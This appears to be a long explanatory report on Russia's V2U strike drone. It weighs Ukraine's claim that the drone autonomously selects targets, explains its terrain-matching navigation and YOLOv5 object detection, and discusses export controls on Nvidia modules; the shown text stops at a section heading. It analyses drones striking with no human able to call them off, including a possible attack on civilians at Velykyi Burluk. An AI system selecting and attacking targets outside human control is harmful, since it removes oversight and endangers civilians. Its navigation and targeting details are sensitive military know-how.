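# The Russian V2U Strike Drone and Ukraine's 2025 Claim That It Selects Its Own Targets

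## What did Ukraine's military intelligence disclose, and how is the drone said to work?

The V2U is a small strike drone that Russian forces have flown against Ukraine since early 2025. It is a loitering munition, meaning that it carries a warhead, flies over an area until a target appears, and then dives into the target. On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, GUR (also written HUR or DIU in English-language sources), published a breakdown of the aircraft and its electronics. GUR described the V2U's key feature as an "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (translated by Hubina, 2025, in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). If that is right, the drone can select what or whom it strikes without a soldier making the choice.

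GUR is part of Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and dates from 1992, according to Wikipedia's *Main Directorate of Intelligence (Ukraine)*. As a party to the war, it has an obvious interest in alarming Ukraine's allies about Russian weapons and the Western parts inside them. It announced the findings on Telegram, according to NV's *AI-driven drone used by Russia in Sumy poses new threat* (2025), and published the data on its War and Sanctions portal, a public database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons and the firms said to supply them. The V2U entry named two Russian and two Chinese companies.

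In the text carried by Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025), GUR stated as fact that the drone searches for and selects targets by itself, that its computer is built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, and that a pilot can also fly it over a mobile-phone network. GUR was less certain about navigation, saying that the single GPS receiver "probably" meant the Russians had given up on satellite navigation and that the drone "presumably" found its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs. Some coverage, including UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*, presents the image comparison as fact.

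GUR hedged its account of the navigation software but not its account of target selection. The difference is odd, because both depend on software, and what software does is harder to establish from a wreck than which computer or modem the drone carries. The portal's own data sheet says only "automatic targeting possible", as quoted by Vincent (2025) in *AI-enabled Russian loitering munition built on NVIDIA, Sony & Intel components*. That is a much weaker claim than saying the drone does target automatically.

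### Why both armies want drones that need no radio link

An ordinary strike drone depends on radio for both control and navigation. Its pilot receives video and sends commands over a radio link, and the drone works out its position from navigation satellites. Electronic warfare attacks both by jamming or faking the signals. Satellite signals arrive so weak that a jammer can drown them out by filling the same frequencies, and a transmitter that imitates them can make the receiver compute a false position, according to Justin Bronk and Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute in London, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*. Losing the control link is worse. Most drones then fall or drift off course, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

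Both armies have tried two ways around this. One is to connect the pilot to the drone with a fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed but adds weight and ties each drone to one operator. The other is to have the drone do part of the pilot's work using machine vision, software that extracts information from camera images. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) dates both sides' push for machine vision to at least mid-2023 and describes Ukraine's as a response to drones losing their signal before they reached the target.

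In the spring of 2025, people still disagreed about how well the automatic final approach worked. Breaking Defense (2025) credited Ukrainian drones that use it with three or four times the hit rate of remote-controlled ones. The Institute for the Study of War reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said it performed poorly on the small drones used along the front line. He said it normally worked on longer flights by fixed-wing drones, a category that includes the V2U.

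### From Kazan to the front

GUR traces the V2U to a "Tanker Day" show in the Russian city of Kazan in September 2024. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* reproduces a photograph, dated 8 September, of cadets from the city's tank command school with what appear to be V2Us. When GUR published, it was unclear who had designed the drone. Its first known combat use was in February 2025, in the Sumy region of north-eastern Ukraine.

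Most of what outsiders knew before 9 June came from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio specialist known as "Flash". He works closely with Ukraine's armed forces, has inspected recovered V2Us, and by September 2026 was an adviser to President Zelenskyy, so he is not a neutral observer. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* gives the dates of his main posts. On 16 May 2025 he reported 30 to 50 flights a day across three areas of the front, and guessed that the Russians were using them to train the drone's software. On 21 May he reported an attack by a version with a petrol engine. By 2 June, a week before GUR's statement, the Institute for the Study of War was already relaying reports that the drone selected targets itself and needed no operator to authorise the strike. GUR's statement mainly added official backing for this claim and a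 list of the drone's parts.

The figure of 30 to 50 flights a day is one specialist's estimate for a short period, so it would be rash to base a yearly total on it. Over a month, that rate would mean 900 to 1,500 launches. Earlier in May, however, Beskrestnov had described the V2U as less common than the Lancet, Russia's best-known loitering munition, according to Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare*. Russia launched roughly 400 Lancets in September 2025, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Lancet use may well have been higher in the spring, and V2U use may have climbed quickly during May, which could explain the discrepancy.

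In August 2025 Beskrestnov reported a reconnaissance version of the V2U on all fronts, which lands by parachute. According to Hubina's *New AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025), it lacks the central tail stabilisers of the strike version. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) describes V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

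### The airframe and its range

Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* lists GUR's published figures for the aircraft: a wingspan of 1.2 metres, a payload of up to 3.5 kg, a cruising speed of 60 km/h, a flight time of up to one hour and a 34 ampere-hour battery, which powers an electric motor and propeller. Crews launch it from a catapult. The 2.9 kg warhead, a Russian KOFZBCh-3, combines an armour-piercing shaped charge with fragmentation and incendiary effects.

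Beskrestnov has put the drone's range at 40 to 60 km on one occasion and 80 km on another. The lower estimate roughly matches the published speed and endurance, but the higher one does not. At 60 km/h, the drone can fly 60 km in its one hour of endurance, all of it outbound because the strike version does not return. Twenty minutes of searching would leave 40 km for the approach. Flying 80 km would take an hour and twenty minutes, or a steady tailwind of 20 km/h. Either GUR's endurance figure is too low or the 80 km estimate is too high, and the lower range, which CSIS also adopts, is safer to use. That range is measured from the catapult, not the front line.

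GUR's figures describe only the electric aircraft. Beskrestnov said the petrol version had let the Russians attack a Ukrainian site from 100 km away, according to dev.ua's *Ukrainian military officer reports Russian drone with AI*. At the electric model's speed, that flight would take an hour and forty minutes, much longer than GUR says the battery lasts.

The V2U resists jamming, but it is slow and can still be shot down. In June 2025, Ukrainian pilots brought down two V2Us with small interceptor drones, according to Militarnyi's *‘Dronefall’ has reached the latest Russian V2U drones*.

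### Finding the way without satellites

Besides inertial sensors that register its turns and accelerations, the drone has four parts that bear on navigation: a single GPS module, a camera with a Sony sensor (12.3 megapixels according to the portal, 14 according to Beskrestnov), a Chinese laser rangefinder that points at the ground, and a 128-gigabyte Chinese solid-state drive. The sources differ on how much the GPS module matters. GUR took the presence of only one module as a sign that the Russians no longer rely on satellites, presumably because a designer who did would have added some protection against jamming. Euromaidan Press treats satellite positioning as the V2U's normal method and the rest as a backup. The software could use satellites where they work and ignore them where they do not.

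The backup is terrain matching, which finds the drone's position by comparing the ground below with stored images or height data. The image version works roughly as follows. Before the flight, the crew loads aerial or satellite photographs in which every pixel has a known map coordinate. In the air, inertial sensors supply a running estimate of position, which drifts as small errors accumulate. The camera photographs the ground, and software corrects the picture for height and heading so that its scale and orientation match the stored map. The software then compares the picture with each place in the area where the drone ought to be and scores the fit. Rivers, roads and the edges of forests make the best landmarks. The software takes the place with the best score as the true position, resets the drifting estimate to it, and repeats the process.

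Such a map takes little storage. At one metre per pixel and three bytes per pixel, a square kilometre needs 3 megabytes, so a corridor 60 km long and 10 km wide would use less than 2 gigabytes of the drive. The remaining space could hold much finer imagery, many alternative routes or recorded video.

Height data offer a second method, and here the rangefinder comes in. If the drone knows its altitude above sea level, it can subtract the measured distance to the ground and obtain the height of the terrain:

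ground height = altitude − measured distance

If the drone flies level at 300 metres and its laser measures 180, 165 and 172 metres to the ground at three successive points, the ground lies at 120, 135 and 128 metres. A single height of 120 metres would fit thousands of places on a map, but a long string of heights at known spacing fits very few. Bronk and Watling note that the method requires low, level flight, and Euromaidan Press says the V2U flies that way. Euromaidan Press also says camera matching is less accurate at low altitude, which would explain why the designers wanted both methods.

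Flat farmland has few height differences for the laser to measure. Camera matching is less reliable where shelling has changed the landscape since the stored photographs were taken, as Calibre Defence points out. No outside source has shown V2U software performing either kind of match. GUR presumed the camera method, and Beskrestnov inferred the height method from the rangefinder.

*Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, traces this navigation technique to the American Tomahawk cruise missile of the 1980s. The comparable unit in Russia's Kh-101 missile uses an Intel 386 processor and weighs about 20 kg. According to the study, a hobbyist's board the size of a credit card can now do the same work, and Russia fits such boards to several drones. An Nvidia Jetson Orin has more computing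 power than this kind of navigation needs. Molfar and AIN associate that module with detecting and classifying possible targets.

### From a camera frame to a labelled box

Jetson Orin is Nvidia's family of small, cheap computer modules that run neural networks inside a device without a network connection. Robot makers and Western drone firms such as Helsing and Skydio buy them. The module plugs into a carrier board, which supplies power and sockets for the camera, the drive and the modem. GUR identified the V2U's board as a Leetop A203, a Chinese product. Long War Journal and CSIS both name the Leetop A603, and neither explains the difference. One of the two names may be a mistake, or the Russians may have changed boards between batches, since photographs show other changes to the design. The choice of board hardly affects the drone's abilities, because the Orin module does the calculating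 in either case.

The module's software is less certain than its hardware. CSIS reports, without giving details of the examination, that the software includes a trained YOLOv5 network. YOLOv5 is a freely available object detector, a program that identifies and locates objects in an image. It processes each frame in a single pass, which makes it fast enough for a moving aircraft.

The software first shrinks the frame to a standard size and turns it into a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The grid then passes through many layers of small filters. The values in these filters come from training, in which developers show the network large numbers of pictures with the right answers already marked and adjust the filters until its answers agree. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or a gun barrel. At the end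 the network puts out thousands of candidate boxes. Each has four numbers for its position and size, a score for how likely it is to contain any object at all, and a score for every category the developers trained. The confidence for a category is the product of the two scores:

confidence = score for an object × score for the category, given an object

A box with scores of 0.9 for "object" and 0.8 for "truck" is labelled a truck with confidence 0.72. The software discards every box below a chosen confidence threshold. If several boxes of the same category overlap heavily, it keeps only the one with the highest confidence, since they probably surround the same object. This leaves a few labelled boxes, and the process repeats on the next frame a fraction of a second later.

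A network can give a wrong label a high confidence score, especially when a scene is unlike its training pictures, and it can only choose among the categories it has. If one of these is "truck", it may give that label to both an army truck and a baker's delivery truck. Lowering the confidence threshold reduces missed targets but produces more false alarms. Calibre Defence thought such a detector was well capable of recognising armoured vehicles and howitzers because they look so distinctive, but noted in June 2025 that outsiders did not know what the V2U's developers had trained it to engage.

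Two published descriptions of the V2U don't fit well with how YOLOv5 works. Euromaidan Press says the drone scans for objects that match pre-loaded images of tanks and rocket launchers. Terrain matching uses stored images in this way, but a trained detector stores filter values instead of pictures. CSIS writes that the network recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 does assign objects to categories, and it processes one still frame at a time, without regard to motion. Either the V2U runs something besides YOLOv5 or the description is imprecise.

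### Who picks the target

After the software labels the boxes on the screen, a person or a program has to choose one, and the drone has to fly into the object it marks. The flying is the simpler part. Software measures how far the box is from the centre of the picture, moves the control surfaces to reduce that distance, and repeats this with each new frame until impact. The steering is the same whether a person or a program chose the box.

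A remote pilot chooses the target, watching the drone's video and flying it in by hand, a method known as first-person view (FPV). GUR stated as fact that the V2U could be flown this way over LTE, the standard behind 4G mobile phones. The drone carries a modem sold under the Russian brand Microdrive, with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, so it can connect over Ukrainian territory as a phone would. This costs little and needs no Russian transmitter nearby, but it works only where Ukraine's own network reaches.

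With terminal guidance, software controls the last part of the flight. A person finds the target on the video and marks it, and the software keeps the drone on course even if jamming then cuts the link. CSIS describes a version of this function on the Molniya, a cheap Russian drone made of foam and plywood. Once the operator had locked on, the software followed a patch of strong contrast and could not tell a tank from a tractor. When this kind of guidance fails, the drone misses the target the operator chose. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in footage from January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

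In autonomous target selection, people decide where to send the drone and which categories count as targets, but the software chooses the particular vehicle or person to attack. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) describes an attack by Molniya drones on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three people. Ukrainian specialists who examined the drones' Jetson Orin computers concluded that operators had designated an area or a target and that the drones had then selected the object to hit, probably propane tanks. This differs only slightly from homing on a target an operator has marked, and a Molniya doing either looks much the same from the outside.

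Reports on the V2U often blur this distinction. In one article summarising GUR's data, Militarnyi wrote that the software recognises objects and can guide the munition to the target, which would also be true of a drone with terminal guidance alone. In another, Militarnyi said the software was responsible for "target acquisition and selection". Only the second description matches GUR's headline claim. Whether the evidence supports that claim is a separate question from whether the hardware could select targets.

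A drone that selects its own targets may still be under some human control. In the common terms, which Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN use, a human is "in the loop" when the weapon cannot strike without an operator's approval, "on the loop" when it can strike by itself but an operator is watching and can stop it, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene. The V2U that GUR described in June 2025 had a two-way LTE link, so any of the three was technically possible. According to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, Beskrestnov later reported at least three V2Us with no modem. Operators had no channel through which to call off a strike by those drones.

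## How strong is the evidence that the V2U chooses its own targets?

Russia has probably flown V2Us that chose their own targets, but nobody has published proof. The evidence is stronger for drones that Ukrainians recovered from September 2025 onwards, which had no modem, than for the ones GUR described in June 2025, which a person could still fly.

Four kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and any one of them can mislead on its own. A capable onboard computer shows only that the drone could run recognition software. The software can show which objects the developers trained it to recognise and, if the decision-making code is readable, what the drone does after finding one. Even a drone with an excellent object detector may still need an operator to approve the attack. A missing radio link shows that nobody could steer the drone or call it off, but the drone may be flying to fixed coordinates.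 Strikes show how the drone behaves, although a piloted drone and an autonomous one can behave alike.

### What GUR claimed and what it showed

GUR says the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets", in Hubina's translation. This goes further than the portal's specification, which, according to Vincent, lists object recognition but lists automatic targeting only as "possible". The two accounts can both be true if target selection is an optional mode that a crew switches on when it expects to lose the link, or if "select" means that the software proposes a target and an operator approves it. GUR didn't explain which it meant.

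The material Ukraine released covered the airframe, the electronics and the suppliers, which cannot establish who picks the target. Even a complete account of the software would not show whether a person or the program had chosen the target on a particular flight, because the drones of June 2025 could be flown remotely over LTE.

### Inside the computer

The Jetson Orin is modest evidence that the designers wanted the V2U to do more than follow a target picked by an operator, since Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN note that much simpler boards can already do that. But they add that removing the operator's approval requires no new hardware or software, so an inspector cannot tell from the parts whether the drone still needs it. A weak computer would be more informative, because it would count against autonomy. CSIS cited the lack of advanced onboard computing when it assessed claims of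 autonomy for the Orion, a large Russian reconnaissance and strike drone.

Ukrainian specialists have read at least some of the data the V2U carries. According to Hubina, Beskrestnov reported in August 2025 that he had found the names of several versions in captured drones, including a courier model that had not yet appeared. Kateryna Bondar reported a YOLOv5 network in her April 2026 study for CSIS. In September 2026 Beskrestnov said that most of the data on downed Russian drones was encrypted, but that he could see the names of objects the network handled, including "tank", "car", "railway" and "locomotive". He added that the network had learned to recognise Nova Poshta, Ukraine's big parcel company.

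It is unclear whether this list comes from a V2U. In the version quoted by the Russian state outlet RT in *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), Beskrestnov gives the list just after discussing Molniya drones. Bigmir.net's *ШІ на борту дронів* (2026) names both types, then applies the list to Russian drones generally. Even if the list is the V2U's, it shows only what the network can recognise, not what the drone does next. Code that chose one object and began the dive without waiting for approval would show that the drone chooses its own targets. According to Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026), Ukrainian investigators reported readable recognition code in a drone from the July 2026 Zaporizhzhia attack, but that drone was a Molniya.

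Beskrestnov also said that the V2U's storage had grown from 128 gigabytes to between 2 and 4 terabytes, and took this as a sign that its neural networks were growing. That seems doubtful, because even the largest standard version of YOLOv5 takes up less than one gigabyte. Map images or recorded video would fill a large drive much sooner, and neither has much to do with choosing targets.

A bigger problem is that CSIS says the network works by contrast, shape and motion, which does not fit YOLOv5. A program that follows contrast can stay on a target that a person has marked, but it cannot tell a truck from a bright roof, so it could not search an area for trucks. If CSIS's description were right, it would undercut CSIS's own conclusion that the drone selects targets. The description is more likely a mistake. CSIS describes the Molniya's simpler tracker in similar terms in the preceding case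 study and may have carried the wording over. Beskrestnov's list of object names also points to a classifier.

### The missing modem

In September 2025, Beskrestnov reported at least three V2Us without a modem. Earlier drones had carried the modem on top, under a cover, and he published a photograph of the empty space. According to Mezha, he said jammers now had "nothing to suppress". CSIS dates the change slightly later. It says that drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external communication system. Either Ukraine found more drones without modems that autumn or CSIS has the date wrong.

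GUR's parts list also included an Intel card for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Even if the later drones kept it, ordinary Wi-Fi does not reach an operator tens of kilometres away.

So nobody was picking targets for these drones during the flight, but someone could have picked them beforehand. A V2U that navigates by terrain matching could fly to the coordinates of a bridge or fuel depot and dive, much as a cruise missile does, without recognising any object. V2U attacks on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 don't show whether the drones chose their own targets, because the coordinates of a petrol station could have been entered before launch.

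The drone's computer is the best evidence against this explanation. According to Molfar and AIN, a hobbyist's board is enough for image-based navigation, but CSIS reports that the drones without communications still carried enough computing power to run recognition software. Designers who left out communications but kept a computer suited to finding and classifying objects probably meant it to find the target. This is an inference about purpose, but it is stronger evidence than anything GUR published in June 2025.

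Removing the modem also deprived the Russians of data, because a strike drone with no link sends back no video and does not return. In May 2025 Beskrestnov had guessed that the flights were meant to train the software. Calibre Defence thought this plausible only if the Russians recovered the drones or received their data some other way, so strike drones without a modem can't have been much use for training. Their developers either trusted the software by then or did not much care what it hit.

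CSIS concludes from the drone's missing link, its computer and its reported behaviour in combat that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. "Likely" is fair, but the V2U case study describes autonomous target selection as fact. CSIS did not examine a drone. Bondar worked from open sources and interviews, and her team followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, which might have provided evidence from the Russian side. But the case study links to only one Telegram channel, Beskrestnov's. The CSIS study is a careful outside reading of mostly Ukrainian evidence and should not count as a second, independent finding.

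Another outside writer, Dubow (2026), seems to apply a stricter standard. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* says the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026 "may be the first case" of Russia using a drone that relied entirely on its onboard AI to target and detonate. If so, either the V2U flights of 2025 did not rely entirely on onboard AI in this way, or there was too little evidence to show that they did.

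### Seven drones over Velykyi Burluk

The best-known account of V2Us choosing a target concerns Velykyi Burluk, a settlement in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported on 24 May 2025 that seven of the drones had attacked it. According to Long War Journal, which gives the fullest version in English, the drones apparently detected a cluster of vehicles near a Nova Poshta facility and people at a nearby market, and selected them as targets. They first formed a circle, identifying one another by the colours painted on their wings, and then dived. Calibre Defence calls the incident an attempted strike. Neither publication gives casualty figures.

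Beskrestnov is the main source for all of this, including what the drones "noticed" and "decided". CSIS adds that the drones had left a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians, and links to a Ukrainian news site and a video. Confirming that the drones changed their plan would require evidence of the original one, such as a mission file from a recovered drone, and CSIS mentions no such file.

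At least four explanations fit what people on the ground could have seen:

- The software looked for military vehicles and mistook civilian ones for them. Long War Journal raises this possibility, which would mean that the drone could not reliably tell the two apart.
- The developers had told it to attack civilian vehicles. Long War Journal suggests this too, since Ukrainian troops often drive them.
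- One or more operators saw the crowd on video and directed the attack. V2Us of that period had LTE modems, so this was technically possible.
- The Russians had chosen the place in advance. A parcel depot has a fixed address, and drones sent to the same point could circle there before diving.

Beskrestnov's remark about Nova Poshta somewhat supports the second explanation. If Russian developers trained a network to recognise the company's buildings or vans, they may have intended an attack beside a Nova Poshta depot. But he made the remark sixteen months later, possibly about another drone, and the report of the attack also comes from him.

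CSIS applied a stricter test to a Russian claim about the Lancet drone. After the manufacturer publicised a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists studied the footage and told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's than an onboard algorithm's. CSIS reports no comparable analysis for Velykyi Burluk, so the incident is weak evidence of autonomous target selection. Footage of a V2U known to have no modem hitting a vehicle that had only just arrived would be much stronger evidence.

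### The painted wings

Velykyi Burluk is also the main evidence for the claim that V2Us fly as a swarm, coordinating with one another towards a shared aim. Beskrestnov had reported a group of six with different-coloured wings on 18 May. GUR did not address whether V2Us fly as a swarm. Long War Journal assumed that the drones could exchange data over LTE or Wi-Fi, but a drone without the modem could not use LTE.

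CSIS proposes that V2U drones coordinate by watching each other. Six or seven fly at different heights, each with its own wing markings so that the others' cameras and software can tell them apart. If air defences knock one out, the rest scatter and regroup. CSIS calls its reading of the markings "inferential" and acknowledges that it cannot confirm it. But its executive summary omits this caution and lists coordination by visual markings among the observed behaviour.

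Beskrestnov photographed the paint on the wings, but its purpose is a guess. Crews might use it to keep track of which drone carries which route or software version, or to help observers tell drones apart in test footage. Drones would also have difficulty using the paint to recognize one another. A camera that has to photograph the ground for navigation would mostly see drones below or ahead of it, so the lowest drone in a formation would be unaware of the rest.

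Even if V2Us can swarm, that would not show whether they choose their own targets. Seven drones could keep formation by themselves on the way to a building that a Russian officer had chosen, and a drone can choose a target without being part of a swarm.

### The sceptics' case

A week before GUR's statement, the Institute for the Study of War argued that talk of an AI revolution on the battlefield was premature because neither army had used AI drones at scale. It said drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing their link, but still needed people to identify targets. The Institute relayed the early reports about the V2U, but described the drone's flights as tests in groups of two to six.

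Later evidence has weakened part of this. The V2Us without modems show that Russia was willing to send out drones with no operator. By September 2026, according to Bigmir.net, Beskrestnov was calling onboard neural networks a mass-produced Russian solution that had long been working along the whole front.

The Institute's doubts about reliability have held up better. It cited a Ukrainian developer who said that the cameras on small piloted drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. The V2U has a good camera but still faces this problem. If its lens has a 60-degree field of view, the picture at that distance covers about 577 metres from side to side, and a 4.5-metre car spans roughly 32 of the sensor's 4,056 pixels. YOLOv5 normally works on a frame shrunk to 640 pixels, which would leave the car 5 pixels long, too few for dependable recognition. The software could cut the full picture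 into some 35 tiles and search each at full resolution, which would take about 35 times the computation, or the drone could fly closer.

However, a drone that often picks the wrong object is still choosing its own target, so poor recognition is not evidence against autonomy. Molfar and AIN argue that using cheap drones in large numbers would make up for a 25% error rate, at least for an army that accepts the consequences of the errors.

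In Calibre Defence's assessment, written the day after GUR's statement, Sam Cranny-Evans doubted that the V2U could reliably identify the vehicles troops use. Both armies mostly keep their armour back from the front line and move their troops in civilian vehicles, which a drone would struggle to identify as military without seeing uniformed soldiers get in. He found the V2U's autonomous targeting hard to assess because its training was unknown, and he found its navigation more interesting.

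Beskrestnov's list partly answers the question, if it applies to the V2U. A detector can handle the categories "tank" and "locomotive" well. "Car" is the difficult case Cranny-Evans had in mind, and the published list does not distinguish military cars from other cars. Beskrestnov also said that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by the weapon in his hands, but he gave no accuracy figures.

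### Two sources, many articles

Nearly all the coverage relies on GUR or Beskrestnov. Hubina's report of 9 June took GUR's statement from Mezha, which belongs to the same media group as her newspaper. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* strengthened the claim from "search for and select" to "identify and engage targets without human intervention".

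The claims grew further in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Software writes the entries from news articles, and the OECD warns readers not to treat them as its official view. The first entry on the V2U, *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025), restates GUR's claim. A later one, *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine*, lists six Ukrainian articles from 23 to 27 September 2025, all based on a single source, Beskrestnov's report about the missing modem. He had mentioned in passing that a drone had attacked a crowd at a market. The entry describes attacks at "markets" by a drone without any communication channel, and lists death among the types of harm. If he meant the attack at Velykyi Burluk, the drones used there belonged to the generation that still had modems.

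The two original sources are more trustworthy on some claims than on others. GUR gains from making the V2U sound formidable, but its record on the hardware is good. Three weeks before GUR's statement, Beskrestnov had described the Jetson module, the camera, the laser rangefinder and the fast drive. According to Militarnyi, the charity Come Back Alive also published video of two Ukrainian brigades shooting down V2Us. The disagreement over the Leetop board is minor. GUR also hedged on navigation and said nothing about swarms, though it could have exaggerated both. Still, an accurate parts list provides only limited support for a claim about software.

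Beskrestnov has seen more of these drones than any other public source, and he admits that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in this field, which reflects badly on his own side. But an adviser who wanted Ukraine to build more such drones would say the same.

### Moscow's silence and the lack of an outside examination

No Russian official seems to have confirmed or denied the claim about the V2U. The closest statements are about Russian drones in general. In June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, told war correspondents that AI in Russian drones was used for automatic target lock and navigation, according to Vedomosti's *Белоусов: ИИ в российских дронах применяется для распознавания целей и навигации* (2026). Target lock could mean only terminal guidance. Two months later his deputy, Yunus-bek Yevkurov, said AI modules find and strike targets by themselves, according to Sputnik's *俄军加大使用自行打击目标的带有人工智能无人机*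 (2026). His statement is much closer to GUR's claim, but he had just been talking about interceptors, whose targets are other drones.

RT named the V2U in September 2026, under a headline that cites experts as saying Russia has long used such technology. It treated Beskrestnov's remarks as a Ukrainian admission of Russian superiority and disputed none of them. This hardly confirms the claim, since RT was repeating what the Ukrainian side had said and had good reason to welcome a claim that flattered Russia.

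There is little sign that anyone outside Ukraine has examined the claim. Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons* mentions "Ukrainian and allied analysts" who identified parts from crashed drones, but it does not identify the allies, and the finding concerns only components. The British analysts quoted by Euromaidan Press were explaining how rangefinder navigation works in general. Ukraine has the wrecks, and if one of the recovered computers still runs, a foreign laboratory could test the claim directly by playing it recorded video of a road with vehicles, with no operator connected, and checking whether it orders a dive.

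## How did American and Chinese parts reach the drone, and could export controls stop them?

Nobody has publicly traced how the V2U's most important part, the Nvidia computer module, got to Russia. US law already forbids sending one there without a licence. Tighter enforcement could make the modules more expensive and slower to get, but it probably could not cut off the supply to a drone programme that needs so few of them.

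### The parts and the firms GUR named

GUR's list, as Hubina, Militarnyi and Vincent report it, sorts by the country of the maker like this:

| Maker's country | Parts |
|---|---|
| China | Motor (Shanghai Dualsky Models), speed controller (T-MOTOR), carrier board (Leetop), GPS module, servos, solid-state drive, laser rangefinder, power components |
| United States | Jetson Orin module (Nvidia), AC-8265 wireless card (Intel) |
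| Japan | IMX477 image sensor (Sony) |
| Switzerland | Microcontroller (STMicroelectronics) |
| Ireland | Electromagnetic relay (TE Connectivity) |
| Russia | Modem sold under the Microdrive brand, with Chinese components inside |

UNITED24 Media names three of the two Russian and two Chinese companies in GUR's entry: Russia's Khimevraziya and China's Shenzhen Hi-Link Electronic and Wavetel Technology. The fourth may be Microdrive, but that is a guess. Leetop, whose board holds the Nvidia module, is not among the three, so sanctions on them might not affect the supply of the drone's computer.

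Ukraine has since sanctioned 39 people and 55 companies over Russian drones that use AI. Of the companies, 43 are Russian, 10 Chinese and 2 Belarusian, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *President enacts NSDC decision on sanctions against companies*. They include the drone makers Zala Aero and Smart Birds and, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine sanctions Russia’s international AI drone networks*, Neurolab, which develops AI for drones. It is unclear whether the sanctions cover any of the V2U's named suppliers, or whether the United States or the European Union has sanctioned those suppliers.

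### Why one count points to China and another to America

GUR found mostly Chinese parts in the V2U, while CSIS found that American firms made most of the AI-related electronics in Russian drones. Both findings can be right because GUR and CSIS counted different things.

GUR examined all the parts in one model of drone, including the servos. Bondar's study for CSIS started with the more than 5,350 components from all kinds of Russian weapons listed on GUR's portal in January 2026. She kept only the drone parts that could support AI, which left 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors, or 705 in all. Firms with headquarters in the United States made about 57% of the processors, 69% of the memory units and 38% of the sensors. That is roughly 393 parts, or 56% of the total. Chinese firms made less than 9%. The count excluded motors, servos and speed controllers, which account for much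 of the V2U's Chinese content.

CSIS also assigned each part to the country where its maker is headquartered. A chip designed by an American company therefore counts as American even if a Taiwanese factory made it and a Russian buyer bought it in Shenzhen. The 9% figure does not measure China's role as a middleman, and the same study describes China as the main channel through which Western chips reach Russia.

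CSIS's 705 parts include every processor that could in theory run AI software, along with sensors as basic as accelerometers, so not all of them are AI computers. The American lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) reports in *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* that the portal held nine Nvidia records in November 2026, which would be about 2% of the processors CSIS counted. Jackson cautions that database records are not a count of weapons, so neither the CSIS count nor the Nvidia count shows how many modules Russia has bought.

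### What American law forbids

The best-known American limits on AI hardware apply to data-centre chips. The Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department administers, rate a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Under limits the department set in October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China and some other countries. Some data-centre chips need one at lower scores if they have a lot of computing power for their area.

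The 16-gigabyte version of the Jetson Orin NX, which has been found in a Russian missile, scores far below the limit. Nvidia advertises 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but the regulations do not count the half that depends on skipping zeros in the neural network. The remaining 50 trillion, multiplied by 8 bits, gives a score of 400, a twelfth of the limit. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, scores almost 16,000. A limit low enough to cover the Orin NX would also cover ordinary gaming graphics cards.

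The regulations treat a module like this much as they treat other consumer electronics. It falls under category 5A992.c (mass-market products with encryption) or 4A994.l (computers whose chips exceed a modest speed), depending on its encryption functions. A civilian buyer in China does not normally need a licence for either.

The rules for Russia are far stricter. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to send Russia anything on its Commerce Control List, which includes both categories, and its policy is to refuse most applications. The requirement also applies to re-exports, so a Chinese company that bought a module legally would still need American permission to send it on to Russia. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) states in its summary line that AI accelerators are export controlled and hardware that runs AI models locally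 is not, which is roughly true of sales to civilian buyers in China but wrong for Russia.

Export controls are therefore weakest at the second sale, which breaks American law but takes place where American officials have little power to inspect or prosecute. The first sale, from a distributor to a robotics company in Shenzhen, is usually legal and looks like thousands of others.

### How Nvidia goods get to Russia

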